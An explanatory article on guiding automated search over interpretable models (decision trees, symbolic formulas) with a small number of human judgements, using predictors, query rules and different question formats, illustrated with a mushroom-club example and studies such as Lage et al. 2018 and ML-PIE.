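# Using a small number of human judgements to guide automated search over models and explanations

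## Searching many candidates with few human judgements

Search guided by human judgements is a way of choosing among many computer-generated alternatives when only people can assess the quality that matters. The alternatives may be predictive models, formulas, instructions for a chatbot or explanations of a program's decision. A computer can quickly produce thousands of them and measure their accuracy, but it cannot directly measure whether a person understands them, and people tire long before they have examined that many. Researchers therefore collect judgements on a few alternatives, estimate what people would think of the others, and use the estimates to steer the search.

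A decision tree is a predictive model in the form of a flow chart. The reader starts at the top, answers a question at each node ("does the mushroom smell?"), follows the matching branch and ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction ("poisonous"). Very different trees can be about equally accurate. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) built a collection of 500 trees for sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with an accuracy threshold of 95%. Suppose a mushroom club has such a collection and wants the tree its members will understand best.

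Each of the 500 trees is a *candidate*, an item the search could choose. The *optimiser* is the automated procedure that generates or selects candidates to raise a score. A *judgement* is one answer from a person, the *judge*, about one or more candidates. A judgement can be a rating, a ranking, a choice between two trees, or a measured performance, such as the time a member needs to classify a mushroom with a tree.

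A proxy or a predictor can stand in for human judgements that nobody has collected. A *proxy* is a quantity that a computer can calculate without human input, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and that someone chooses before any judgements are collected. A *predictor* is a statistical model fitted to the judgements collected so far, which estimates the judgement of any other candidate. Much of the literature calls a predictor a surrogate, and developers of language models call it a reward model.

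How far to trust a predictor depends on how closely the new candidate resembles those already judged. Suppose the club's members have judged trees of 5 to 15 nodes, all built on smell and colour. Estimating their judgement of a nine-node tree built on smell and colour is *interpolation*. Estimating their judgement of a 60-node tree, or of a nine-node tree built on features that no judged tree contained, is *extrapolation*.

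### Why not write the criterion down?

People usually can't state in a formula what makes a tree understandable, and the same is true even of qualities they recognise at a glance. If the club had a formula, a computer could score all 500 trees without the members' help. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, gives the example of lighting a computer-generated scene: most people can tell good lighting from bad, but lack the skill to produce it. Lage and colleagues add that understanding depends on the reader and on what the reader wants to do. A forager and a toxicologist, for example, may need different trees.

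The usual solution is to measure size. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists depth, the number of nodes and the number of leaves as the standard measures for trees. These are sensible measures because depth is the largest number of conditions a reader could have to check for one mushroom, and each leaf corresponds to one rule the reader could extract from the tree.

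But a small tree can leave the reader understanding little. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for the mushroom data. One tests only whether the mushroom is odourless; the other has an average path length of 6.1. The first is smaller by any measure but shows almost nothing about which combinations of features matter. This argument comes from inspecting the two trees, without testing readers. Evidence from users is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones, while Takagi describes marketing experts who chose among trees derived from 2,300 questionnaires about oral care products and settled on very small sets of rules.

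A rule's content also affects how people rate it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) includes machine-learned rules about which cities offer a high quality of living. Users gave high ratings to a rule based on whether a city has hosted the summer Olympics, and low ratings to one based on whether it has at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The second rule has one more condition, but that hardly explains the difference. A reader can more easily imagine why an Olympic city might be pleasant to live in.

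A proxy can still be good enough. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish evaluation with people from "functionally grounded" evaluation, which uses only a formal definition. In a passage quoted in *Explanation from Specification* (2020), they say the formal definition is most appropriate for classes of models "that have already been validated". For the club, that would mean an earlier study in which similar readers, doing the same task, reliably found trees with fewer nodes easier. Counting nodes would then be enough, at least within the range of trees the study covered. Even without such a study, the club could use a proxy to rule out hopeless cases, such as a tree with 400 nodes, without asking ten people to judge them.

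A search can easily move beyond the kinds of models that people have judged without anyone noticing. *Literati* (2026) presents a method for building trees with more flexible splits and, like most of the field, measures interpretability by depth and number of leaves. On the Rice dataset, trees with a more complex form of split needed only 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of ordinary trees with 40. But each split is also harder to understand, so someone would have to ask readers whether the smaller trees are easier to follow overall, because evidence gathered on ordinary trees cannot settle that.

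### What asking costs

The number of answers a study needs is a simple product:

answers = judges × questions per candidate × candidates judged

Each tree usually needs several judges, because people differ. Each judge usually needs to classify several mushrooms, because a single mushroom takes the reader down only one path through the tree. If the club recruits 10 members and asks each of them to classify 8 mushrooms with every tree, judging all 500 trees takes 10 × 8 × 500 = 40,000 answers, while judging 10 trees takes 800.

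At 15 seconds an answer, the full study would take each member nearly 17 hours, and the small one 20 minutes. But the small study leaves 490 trees, 98% of the collection, with no human judgements, so any conclusion the club draws about them depends on the predictor.

### The loop

The work runs in six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **Generate candidates.** The club's program trains many accurate trees and varies the settings so that they differ. Lage and colleagues varied, among other things, the maximum depth and the number of features available at each split. This step assumes that a good tree is somewhere in the collection. If all 500 begin with the same five questions and differ only in the last branch, no amount of asking will find a tree that begins differently.

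2. **Ask people about a few.** The question has to capture the quality the club wants. Lage and colleagues timed people as they worked out a tree's prediction. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* defines comprehensibility by mistakes instead: the more comprehensible model is the one that people apply to new cases with fewer errors. The two measures can disagree, since a reader may be quick and wrong. The judges also need to resemble the people who will eventually use the tree.

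3. **Fit a predictor.** The program describes every tree by a set of numbers and learns how these relate to the judgements. It can only work if trees with similar descriptions receive similar judgements. Takagi illustrates the problem with faces: eyebrows and mouth affect the impression a face makes far more than hair and nose do, so a measure of similarity that weights them all equally will pair the wrong faces.

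4. **Let the optimiser use it.** The optimiser ranks the 490 unjudged trees by predicted judgement, or builds new trees that score higher still. Now the predictor has to be right about the particular trees that come out on top, which is harder than being right on average, because a tree can reach the top through a prediction that is too generous. Pushed far enough, this becomes overoptimisation: predicted quality keeps rising while the quality people would report stalls or falls.

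5. **Ask again.** A *query rule* decides which trees people see next, for instance those with the best predictions or those about which the predictor is least certain. Their answers go back into step 3. For old and new answers to belong in the same dataset, people must still be using the same standard, and Takagi warns that they often aren't: they score each batch relative to the other items in it.

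6. **Test the result.** People judge the winning tree and a rival, perhaps the smallest tree in the collection. These are *held-out judgements*, which the club has not used to fit the predictor or steer the search. With 10 new judges and 8 mushrooms, comparing two trees takes another 160 answers. The test is only as good as its independence: reusing the answers that made the tree win would count its luck as quality.

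### Interactive evolutionary computation

Researchers were using people to guide automated searches long before they had good predictors. Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidates, discards the weaker ones, and combines and mutates the survivors to make the next generation. Normally a formula called the fitness function decides which candidates survive, but in interactive evolutionary computation a person decides instead. The template for this approach was a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which drew branching, insect-like figures and let the user pick the parents of the next batch.

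The idea spread widely. Takagi's survey covers about 250 papers, on subjects from hearing aids to robot movement. In one project, professional tasters in Berlin guided the search for a blend of five kinds of coffee bean until they could not tell the blend from the target coffee.

Human evaluation was the bottleneck in these searches. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC* (Pallez, Collard and colleagues, 2008) describes a typical session as about 20 candidates on the screen for about 20 generations, or 400 evaluations. Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations and called fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem. *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a University of Illinois patent first filed in 2006, estimates that even a moderately sized problem can need a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations, and that users may tire within an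 hour or two. Tired users stop early, and their judgements become less consistent before they do, so the search receives worse guidance just when the remaining candidates are getting hard to tell apart.

Some remedies made each judgement easier. Takagi reports that replacing a 100-point scale with five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue, and that the coarser scores did little harm in the first 10 or 20 generations, which was as long as people could continue. Pallez and colleagues proposed inferring preferences from the user's gaze, but they tested the idea only with a mouse in place of an eye tracker.

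The other remedy was to predict the person's judgements. One early system estimated scores for 200 candidates from their distance to those the user had already scored, and showed the user only the 10 with the highest estimates. When researchers arranged candidates on the screen by predicted score, the predictions did well in simulation, but tests with people found no significant drop in fatigue. Another group trained a neural network to remove unmusical melodies before anyone heard them, and found the task very hard.

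Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, addressed the problem for interactive genetic algorithms, a common form of interactive evolution. The University of Illinois patent describes their approach, called synthetic fitness, in detail. The user sees two candidates and picks the better one or calls it a draw. The program records the choices as arrows in a graph, counts how many candidates lie above and below each one along chains of arrows, and uses these counts to produce a complete ranking. It then fits a regression to the ranking, searches for candidates that score well on the regression, and mixes them into the next round of comparisons. If the user's choices contradict each other, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the arrows form a circle and the program deletes the oldest choice in it.

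The inventors wanted a predictor that would preserve the order of the user's choices and give useful estimates beyond the candidates already judged. Averaging the scores of the nearest judged candidates can fail to do either. Suppose a candidate's true score is simply its number, and the user has judged 40, 42 and 45. Averaging the three gives candidate 41 an estimated score of about 42.3, which wrongly ranks it above 42. An average also can't exceed the best score already seen, so it gives the optimiser no basis for searching further. A fitted straight line avoids both problems if the true relationship is close to linear.

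The patent reports a three- to sevenfold reduction in user evaluations, but the test was easy. A single user worked on OneMax, a toy problem in which the best candidate is the string of digits with the most ones. A linear model fits that problem perfectly, and the comparison was with a theoretical estimate of what an ordinary interactive algorithm would need, so the result is weak evidence of what the method would save on qualities as complex as understanding. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues reported a tenfold reduction, also on OneMax, by having the user pick a favourite from a small subset of a large population only once every several generations.

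*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* reports a less encouraging result from a more realistic trial, in which users designed a vibrating part for a micromachine. A predictor made of four simple rules matched the user's score 77% of the time and cut human effort by 51%. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation but could not match the rules' accuracy on data from user tests, because people scored the designs so differently. Fitting a separate predictor to each user avoids this problem, but *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) notes that such a model may be slow to adapt to what the user is doing now, and that even one refitted after every choice can follow the latest preference too closely or not closely enough.

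## Two complete searches for models people can understand

The early systems showed that a predictor could save people work, but mostly on toy problems. Two later experiments ran the complete search with real data and real judges. In 2018 Lage and colleagues searched a fixed collection of decision trees for those that people could follow fastest. In 2021 Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, let students steer the evolution of mathematical formulas by repeatedly choosing the easier of two. In both experiments the judgements pushed the search towards simpler models, but a good proxy could have done almost as well.

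### Searching for the tree people follow fastest

Lage and colleagues wrote their goal as a product to maximise over all models M, given the data X:

p(X|M) × p(M)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the model fits the data. The second, the prior, is a preference among models that does not come from the data. Researchers usually write the prior as a formula, such as one that favours models with few variables. Here it represents how understandable the model is, and the researchers estimated it by asking people.

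They discarded every model that fell below an accuracy threshold and put no penalty on the rest. The remaining candidates all had the same likelihood, so the search only had to find the one with the highest p(M). For the mushroom trees, the threshold was 95%, although a tree can reach 100%. For the census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the threshold was 80% and the best trees reached 83%. Accepting models a few points less accurate than the best made the collection more varied.

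For each input x, such as one mushroom, the human score of a model was:

score(x, M) = maximum time − mean response time

The response time is how long a person takes to work out what the model predicts for x, a task known as simulation. If the mean response time exceeds the maximum, which is set high enough to cut off only outliers, the score is zero. Averaging the scores over a sample of inputs estimates p(M). If the mushroom club sets the maximum at 60 seconds and its members average 22 seconds on one tree and 35 on another, the trees score 38 and 25. As long as no mean exceeds the maximum, ranking trees by this score is the same as ranking them by mean response time.

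Nobody can trace a neural network by hand in a minute, so for networks the researchers used small local trees as stand-ins. They took one input, generated 10,000 variations close to it and recorded whether the network gave each variation the same answer as the original. They then trained a tree to predict this, making it deeper until it matched the network on at least 90% of a separate set of variations. A person would be timed on that tree. If nearly all the variations got the same answer, the input was far from any boundary between answers and there was nothing to explain, so the input received the maximum score. The score of a whole network was:

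p(M) ∝ (share of inputs near a boundary × average human score there) + (share far from a boundary × maximum time)

This formula can favour the wrong network. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a network with 30% of its inputs near a boundary and an average score of 35 there gets 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 60 = 52.5. Another network has only 10% of its inputs near a boundary, but its local trees are so hard to read that they score 5. It gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 54.5, so the formula ranks it higher. Lage and colleagues used networks only in simulations, so they never tested this part of the design with people.

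The collections held 500 trees for each of three datasets and 250 networks for a fourth dataset, on types of forest cover. The researchers predicted the scores of unjudged models with a Gaussian process, which uses each model's similarity to the judged ones to estimate its score and the uncertainty of that estimate. They measured similarity by feature importance, which is how heavily a model relies on each input feature. Two trees that rely on smell and colour to the same degree count as alike, even if one has many more nodes. The predictor therefore had no direct information about size, which most proxies measure.

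The query rule picked the unjudged tree with the lowest value of:

predicted response time − κ × uncertainty

The researchers found that κ = 1 worked well. With this setting, a tree with a predicted time of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 2 has a value of 18. A tree with a predicted time of 24 seconds and an uncertainty of 9 has a value of 15, so people see it first. Its predicted time is longer, but its prediction is less certain, so it could turn out to be much faster.

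### What happens when the proxy is wrong

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations in which a computable quantity stood in for human judgement. They used four quantities: the average path length through the tree, the average number of distinct features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features used anywhere in the tree. They assumed that people cared about one of these, found the best model by that measure, and checked its rank by another. The best model by one measure could rank very low by another, so a team that optimised the wrong proxy could miss the model its users wanted.

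The pattern of misranking on the researchers' own synthetic dataset differed sharply from the pattern on the real datasets, so a synthetic dataset is a poor way to find out which proxy to trust.

People can answer only a small number of questions, so a second simulation compared the right measure computed on a few inputs with the wrong measure computed on 1,000. On every dataset, using the right measure on the small sample could select better models than using the wrong measure on the larger one, though the networks needed more inputs than the trees. This is the experiment's best argument for asking people at all, but the simulation leaves out some of the error in human answers. Its only source of error is that a few inputs may be unrepresentative, whereas human answers also vary because people get distracted and read at different speeds.

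The third simulation tested the search. For each measure, the researchers ran the search 100 times from different starting points, with 10 rounds each, and compared the results with 1,000 random draws of 10 models. The search found better models than random picking for all four measures. This shows that the predictor and query rule can work when the judge is perfectly consistent, as the simulated judge was.

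### The runs with people

The judges were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning. Nine of them judged each tree in the mushroom run and seven in the census run. In each of 10 rounds, each person answered 8 questions about one tree, and the group's mean response time determined which tree they saw next. The mushroom run took 9 × 8 × 10 = 720 answers to cover 10 trees, 2% of the collection. At the end, the same people judged two more trees chosen using proxies.

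Mean response times fell over the rounds until they were comparable to those for the best trees chosen by proxy. Lage and colleagues report this as a trend because, with so few judges, the differences between trees were not statistically significant. Accuracy was above 85% throughout.

The search converged on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and on one with the fewest features on the census data. It was not given any of these measures, so the human judgements alone led it to different proxies on different data. A team that used node count as its proxy from the start would have done well on the mushroom data but might have done worse on the census data.

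But if the winning trees coincide with proxy winners, the researchers could have found them with fewer human answers by picking the best tree by each of the four proxies and asking people about only those. For the mushrooms, this would have taken 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 answers, less than half of what the search used. This shortcut fails if people want something that none of the four proxies captures, and the full search is then worth the extra answers. Neither run produced such a case.

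Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because people had more experience by the time they saw the later trees. To estimate the effect, the researchers had one user take the same quiz 10 times. That person's mean response time fell by about 2 seconds between the first quiz and the last, which the researchers considered small next to the differences between trees, though one person's result is weak evidence about how nine others learn. In the comparison with the proxy-chosen trees, practice put the search at a disadvantage, because the judges saw the proxy-chosen trees last.

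The original plan had been to recruit judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In a pilot, 33 people answered questions about a tree with medium-length paths and 24 others about a tree with long paths, for $2 each. The mean response time was slightly higher for the medium tree (31.6 seconds, with a standard error of about 3.0) than for the long one (30.9 seconds, with a standard error of about 2.3), but the median was lower (26.9 seconds versus 30.3).

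The uncertainty of the difference between those means is about 3.8 seconds, the square root of 3.0² + 2.3². Reducing it to 1 second would take about 14 times as many people. Even with the pilot's sample sizes, a complete search would have cost around $1,000, so Lage and colleagues gave up on the website. Each worker there saw only one tree, so a tree could look bad because its readers happened to be slow. When the same few people judge every tree, a slow reader adds about the same amount of time to each one.

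### Is response time a good measure?

Response time has one clear advantage over asking people whether they think they could use a model, because it shows whether they can. It also changes with kinds of complexity that a simple count misses. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people, of whom 367 passed the screening. Participants used lists of if-then rules to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

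An extra line in the rules added about 1 second to the response time, while an extra concept, such as a named combination of conditions, added about 6 seconds. Repeating the same conditions in more of the rules had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when they spelled it out in place, the opposite of what a designer might well have expected.

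Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy in that experiment. The instructions told participants to be accurate first and fast second, and the researchers think this is why complexity affected only response time. Without such an instruction, a confusing tree could have short response times because people answered quickly but wrongly. The 2019 analysis therefore used times only from correct answers. The 2018 search kept all responses, which matters less when accuracy is above 85%.

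Participants also rated how easy each set of rules was to use, and the ratings closely tracked response time. This agreement may not show that either one measures understanding, because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they had a reason to like fast questions whether or not they understood them better.

Timing people is practical only for fairly small models. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that people take longer to simulate a model as the number of operations rises, and that working through a neural network sometimes took over 30 minutes. Researchers still time people on decision trees. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people worked out which move a tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and the researchers recorded their response times, accuracy and trust.

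A more serious problem is that people rarely need to simulate a model in real life; they use it to help them make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two tasks using a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food was high in fat. Participants predicted the AI's decision in one experiment and made the decision themselves, with the AI's advice, in the other. Some of the AI's explanations showed similar plates, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised.

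When predicting the AI's decisions, participants preferred and trusted the explanations with similar plates. When making real decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, yet they noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar plates. So a search that rewards models for being easy to simulate, or for being what people say they prefer, may not find the one that leads to the best decisions. If the mushroom club wants a tree that stops its members from eating poisonous mushrooms, it should measure how often they decide correctly with the tree's help, including when the tree is wrong.

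### Evolving formulas to suit one person

Virgolin and colleagues replaced timing with a simple choice. Their system, ML-PIE, looks for a formula that predicts a number from several variables, such as a house price from facts about the neighbourhood. Each formula has at most 25 components, drawn from variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, cubes, logarithms and maximums. A population of 256 formulas evolves for 50 generations. Selection favours formulas that are accurate and predicted to be easy for the user to interpret. The result is a trade-off front, a series of formulas in which each is easier to interpret than the last but less accurate.

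While the formulas evolve, the user sees two of them at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. The evolution continues whether or not the user clicks, and a run takes about 10 minutes. Users made at least 100 comparisons in about half the runs. A hundred comparisons cover at most 200 formulas, under 2% of the 12,800 that the system can evaluate in 50 generations.

The predictor is a small neural network that receives six numbers about each formula:

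- its total size, counting variables, constants and operations;
- the number of operations;
- the number of operations that are not basic arithmetic;
- the longest chain of such operations nested inside each other, as in the logarithm of a logarithm;
- the number of constants;
- the number of distinct variables.

For example, (ln|x₁₂| + x₄) × x₄ has size 6, with three operations, one of them non-arithmetic, no constants and two distinct variables. The predictor makes the same prediction for any other formula with the same six numbers. A user who finds x₄ meaningful and x₁₂ obscure therefore cannot train it to reflect that difference.

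The network learns to rank formulas without ever seeing a numerical rating. Call its scores for the two formulas s₁ and s₂. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = l × (s₁ − s₂), where l = −1 if the user chose the first formula and l = 1 if the user chose the second

Suppose the network scores the two formulas 0.2 and 0.5 and the user picks the first. The loss is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3, and training raises the first score and lowers the second. If the user picks the second, the loss is −0.3 and training moves the scores further apart. The evolution uses the scores only to rank formulas, so it doesn't matter that a score has no meaning on its own.

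The system estimates its uncertainty using dropout, which here switches off a random quarter of the network's units. It scores each formula 10 times with different units missing, then uses the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. The system sends the user the formulas with the largest spread. This rule is based only on uncertainty, whereas the rule in the tree search also favoured trees that looked good.

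ML-PIE first trains the network on 100 random formulas, using scores from an earlier predictor, because a network with random initial settings would send the evolution in a random direction until enough answers arrived. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) fitted that predictor to survey answers from 334 people, who calculated the outputs of formulas and worked out how they would behave when a part changed. ML-PIE therefore starts with a general estimate based on what people could do and adjusts it to one person's preferences.

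The researchers tested these choices with a simulated user whose preferences exactly matched the earlier predictor. They gave the ranking network twice as many answers as a network trained on numerical ratings, because comparisons are easier to give, and the ranking network learned faster. Asking about the most uncertain formulas also sped up learning.

### What 61 students preferred

The judges were 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden. They completed 49 runs on Boston house-price data and 45 on German credit data, where the task is to predict whether an applicant is a good risk. For comparison, the researchers ran the same evolution 100 times per dataset with the earlier predictor as the measure of interpretability, and another 100 times with formula size as the measure.

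The personalised search was somewhat less accurate, mainly on the Boston data. At the most accurate end of the front, all three searches had average test errors between 22.4 and 22.6. Halfway along, the error was 28.9 for ML-PIE, 25.0 for the earlier predictor and 24.2 for size. On the German data, ML-PIE's test errors were about the same as the others or slightly lower. Virgolin and colleagues describe the overall loss as slight. Part of the Boston gap may arise because ML-PIE's formulas were simpler, since the halfway points of different fronts are not necessarily equally simple. The researchers attribute the rest to ML-PIE's predictor, whose scores contain random variation and change during the run.

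The more important test came at the end of each run. Students compared formulas from their own run with formulas of similar accuracy from the other two searches, without knowing which was which. For the simpler formulas, taken from the middle of the front, they had no clear preference. For more complex ones, nearer the accurate end, the results were:

| Dataset | ML-PIE against the earlier predictor | ML-PIE against formula size |
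|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | ML-PIE ahead by almost 15% | ML-PIE ahead by 20% |
| German credit | ML-PIE ahead by 10% | size ahead by about 7% |

ML-PIE won three of the four comparisons, but only marginally, according to the researchers. They attribute its one loss to the German data, on which sums and differences of a few variables already predict fairly well. Such formulas differ mainly in length, so minimising length is enough. The interface also printed each formula's size beneath it, which may have influenced the results, because students who weren't sure what made a formula interpretable could judge by size.

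The students also had to judge the formulas largely by how they looked, because they saw variables as x₅ or x₁₂ and weren't told that one might stand for the number of rooms and another for a crime rate. A banker reading the German formulas with real variable names might choose differently.

### Do people need their own predictor?

ML-PIE's case for a personal predictor depends on people disagreeing about what is interpretable. To measure this disagreement, Virgolin and colleagues had every student's predictor rank the same 9,000 or so formulas and compared the rankings using Spearman's footrule. The footrule adds up how many places each formula moves between two rankings and scales the total so that identical rankings score 0, unrelated ones average 1 and reversed ones score 1.5. With four formulas, the scaling factor is 3/16. Swapping the top two formulas moves each by one place, for a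 score of 3/16 × 2 = 0.375. Reversing the order moves the formulas by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, for a score of 3/16 × 8 = 1.5.

The average footrule distance between two students' rankings was about 0.13, so most students ranked the formulas similarly. Their rankings were closer to each other than to rankings by the earlier predictor (about 0.2) or by formula size (about 0.25). Some pairs of students disagreed much more than average, which the researchers take as support for personalisation.

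The average is stronger evidence for sharing one predictor among students. If students mostly agree, a single predictor could learn from thousands of answers instead of about a hundred, and still reflect their views better than size does. Some of the differences between networks don't reflect taste, since two networks trained on the same person's answers would also vary. But some of the agreement comes from the design, because every network had the same warm-up and received only the same six numbers as input. The participants were also all engineering students, and a mixed group might disagree more.

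Lage and colleagues took the shared approach, averaging response times over their judges. That suits the mushroom club if all members will use the same tree, but if they need different trees, a tree chosen by the average may suit none of them.

The designs also differ in how much human effort they require. A comparison takes one click, and 100 of them in 10 minutes means about 6 seconds each. The mushroom run needed 72 timed answers to learn about a single tree. One person can therefore train an ML-PIE predictor in a sitting, while timing requires a group. But a student comparing two formulas can choose the shorter one without working out either, and the system would not detect this.

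The designs also carry different risks when the predictor is wrong. In a fixed collection, a bad prediction can at most waste a round on a poor tree, because people judge each tree the search picks. An evolving population can produce formulas that score well because of the predictor's mistakes, and the user will never have seen most of the formulas on the final front. Virgolin and colleagues reduced this risk by asking users about formulas from the current population, so the answers covered the kinds of formulas the search was producing at the time. The advantage of evolution is that it can find a formula that nobody thought to put in a collection.

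### A follow-up with the opposite result

Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, including Virgolin, tested a more general version of ML-PIE in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024). They wanted a predictor that could also handle models other than formulas, so they replaced the six hand-picked numbers with counts of how often each operation and variable appears, plus a few measures of shape. This gives 24 numbers for the Boston data.

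In the final comparison this time, the 42 students on average preferred formulas from the searches that used the earlier predictor or size to formulas from their own runs. They had given only about 50 answers per run, half as many as in 2021, and the predictor was often wrong about which formula they would choose. In simulations, too, a predictor trained on fewer than 50 answers usually ranked formulas poorly.

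Students who gave more answers tended to prefer their own formulas, which suggests that the system needs more feedback. But the students chose how many answers to give, and those who gave a lot may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also changed the description of the formulas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of having fewer answers. It does show that the margin in 2021 was narrow enough for a less specialised description and less patient users, together, to reverse the result.

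The simulations also weakened the case for asking about the most uncertain formulas. With the new descriptions, random questions generally worked as well or better. Uncertainty-based questions did better only after 200 to 400 answers, far more than any student is likely to give. The advantage of the warm-up disappeared after 20 to 25 answers.

In another simulation, Nadizar and colleagues compared searches whose predictor learned during the run with searches whose predictor was fully trained from the start. They found no significant difference in the quality of the fronts. A score that changes during the run therefore does not seem to be why ML-PIE lost accuracy in 2021, though random variation from dropout may have played a part.

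### Other ways to collect answers and candidates

Getting more information per click would help with the shortage of answers. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Regression from Multi-Format Human-Preference Feedbacks* (Crochepierre, Boudjeloud-Assala and Barbesant, 2022) presents a system in which users sort formulas into "Best", "Average" and "Bad". The program treats every formula in a higher category as preferred to every formula in a lower one. If a user sorts 10 formulas into groups of 3, 4 and 3, the program gets 3 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 33 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because one misplaced formula affects several of them. Users can also write a better formula. The paper demonstrates the software but reports no user study, so it does not show whether people end up with formulas they prefer.

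Researchers can now try to compute the Rashomon set, all the trees whose performance is close to the best, instead of varying the training settings and hoping that a good tree turns up. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an algorithm that regularly recovers almost the whole set with far less time and memory than earlier methods. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that showing such sets to users would address what may be the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning, how to bring people into the process. Computing the set would also remove much of the luck from the first step of the loop. People could still judge only a few of the trees, so a larger set makes the predictor more important.

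The most recent successor, *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model instead of people to judge candidates. An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrites a type of predictive model to make it more accurate and easier for the language model to simulate. The language model reads a printed description of the fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given input. The score is the share of correct answers. The loop resembles the 2018 search, but answers are so easy to collect that it can score every candidate directly, without a predictor.

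The agents produced 467 models over nine runs. One of them predicted nearly as well as the most accurate existing method in the comparison and scored 0.71 on 157 new questions, where that method scored 0.17. Singh and colleagues designed these models for AI agents to read, so the scores are not evidence that a person would find the models easy to understand. Simulation by a language model also has a weakness as a measure of explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can often predict a classifier's answers by solving the task itself, with little help from the explanation.

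## Choosing what to ask, whom to ask and how often

Lage and colleagues timed people, while Virgolin and colleagues had them click on the easier of two formulas. The mushroom club also has to pick a question format before it collects any answers. The format determines how much effort each answer takes, what the predictor can learn from it and what errors it may contain.

### Five question formats

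| Format | What a member does | What one answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | scores one tree from 1 to 5 | a position on a scale |
| Choice | picks the easier of two trees | one comparison |
| Ranking | puts four trees in order | six comparisons |
| Ranking with distances | places four trees along a labelled scale | six comparisons and the size of each gap |
| Performance | classifies mushrooms with one tree | times and errors |

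A rating is the easiest way to find out whether a tree is good enough. But each member has to apply the same standard to every tree, and a strict member's 3 may mean the same as a lenient member's 4. Asking members to choose between two trees avoids this problem, since a strict member and a lenient one can still agree on which tree is easier. The choice doesn't show, though, whether both trees are terrible or both are excellent.

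In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts both rate and compare the same Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The 150 paintings fell into three categories, with five experts judging each. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which alone would make the rankings steadier, but comparisons still scored higher when the researchers equalised the numbers.

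The comparisons could not show whether the best landscape was as good as the best figure painting, so Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors for the scale. With these anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them. The club could similarly use choices to rank the trees and a few ratings to check whether the best ones are any good.

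Ranking n trees gives n × (n − 1) / 2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking eight gives 28. But the comparisons are not independent, and the member has to keep all eight trees in mind.

Performance measures whether people can use a tree, but it is the slowest format. The club could use choices to shortlist trees and then time members using those, but it should first try both formats on a few trees to check that they favour the same ones.

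### Six formats in one search

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested how the format affects a whole search. They wrote the paper in 2022 and posted it in October 2026. Their participants steered a program towards either a good summary of a news article, by way of four settings, or a good-looking photo, by way of five colour settings. The six formats were:

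- rating one result on a slider;
- choosing between two results;
- rating several results on sliders;
- ranking several results without ties;
- ranking them with ties allowed;
- ranking them with ties and distances.

The researchers analysed data from 360 participants, 30 for each combination of format and task. Each person worked on three articles or three photos. The first four rounds showed results from settings spread across the whole range. After that, an optimiser chose the settings, and participants could stop when satisfied. The search ended after at most 20 rounds.

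People who rated one result at a time needed significantly more rounds than those who chose between two. Choosing between two and ranking with distances took about the same number of rounds, but the rounds differed in length. Converted back into seconds and rounds, the paper's fitted models give these approximate figures:

| | Choice between two | Ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, seconds per round | 40 | 67 |
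| Summaries, rounds | 7 | 7 |
| Photos, seconds per round | 7 | 22 |
| Photos, rounds | 9 | 9 |

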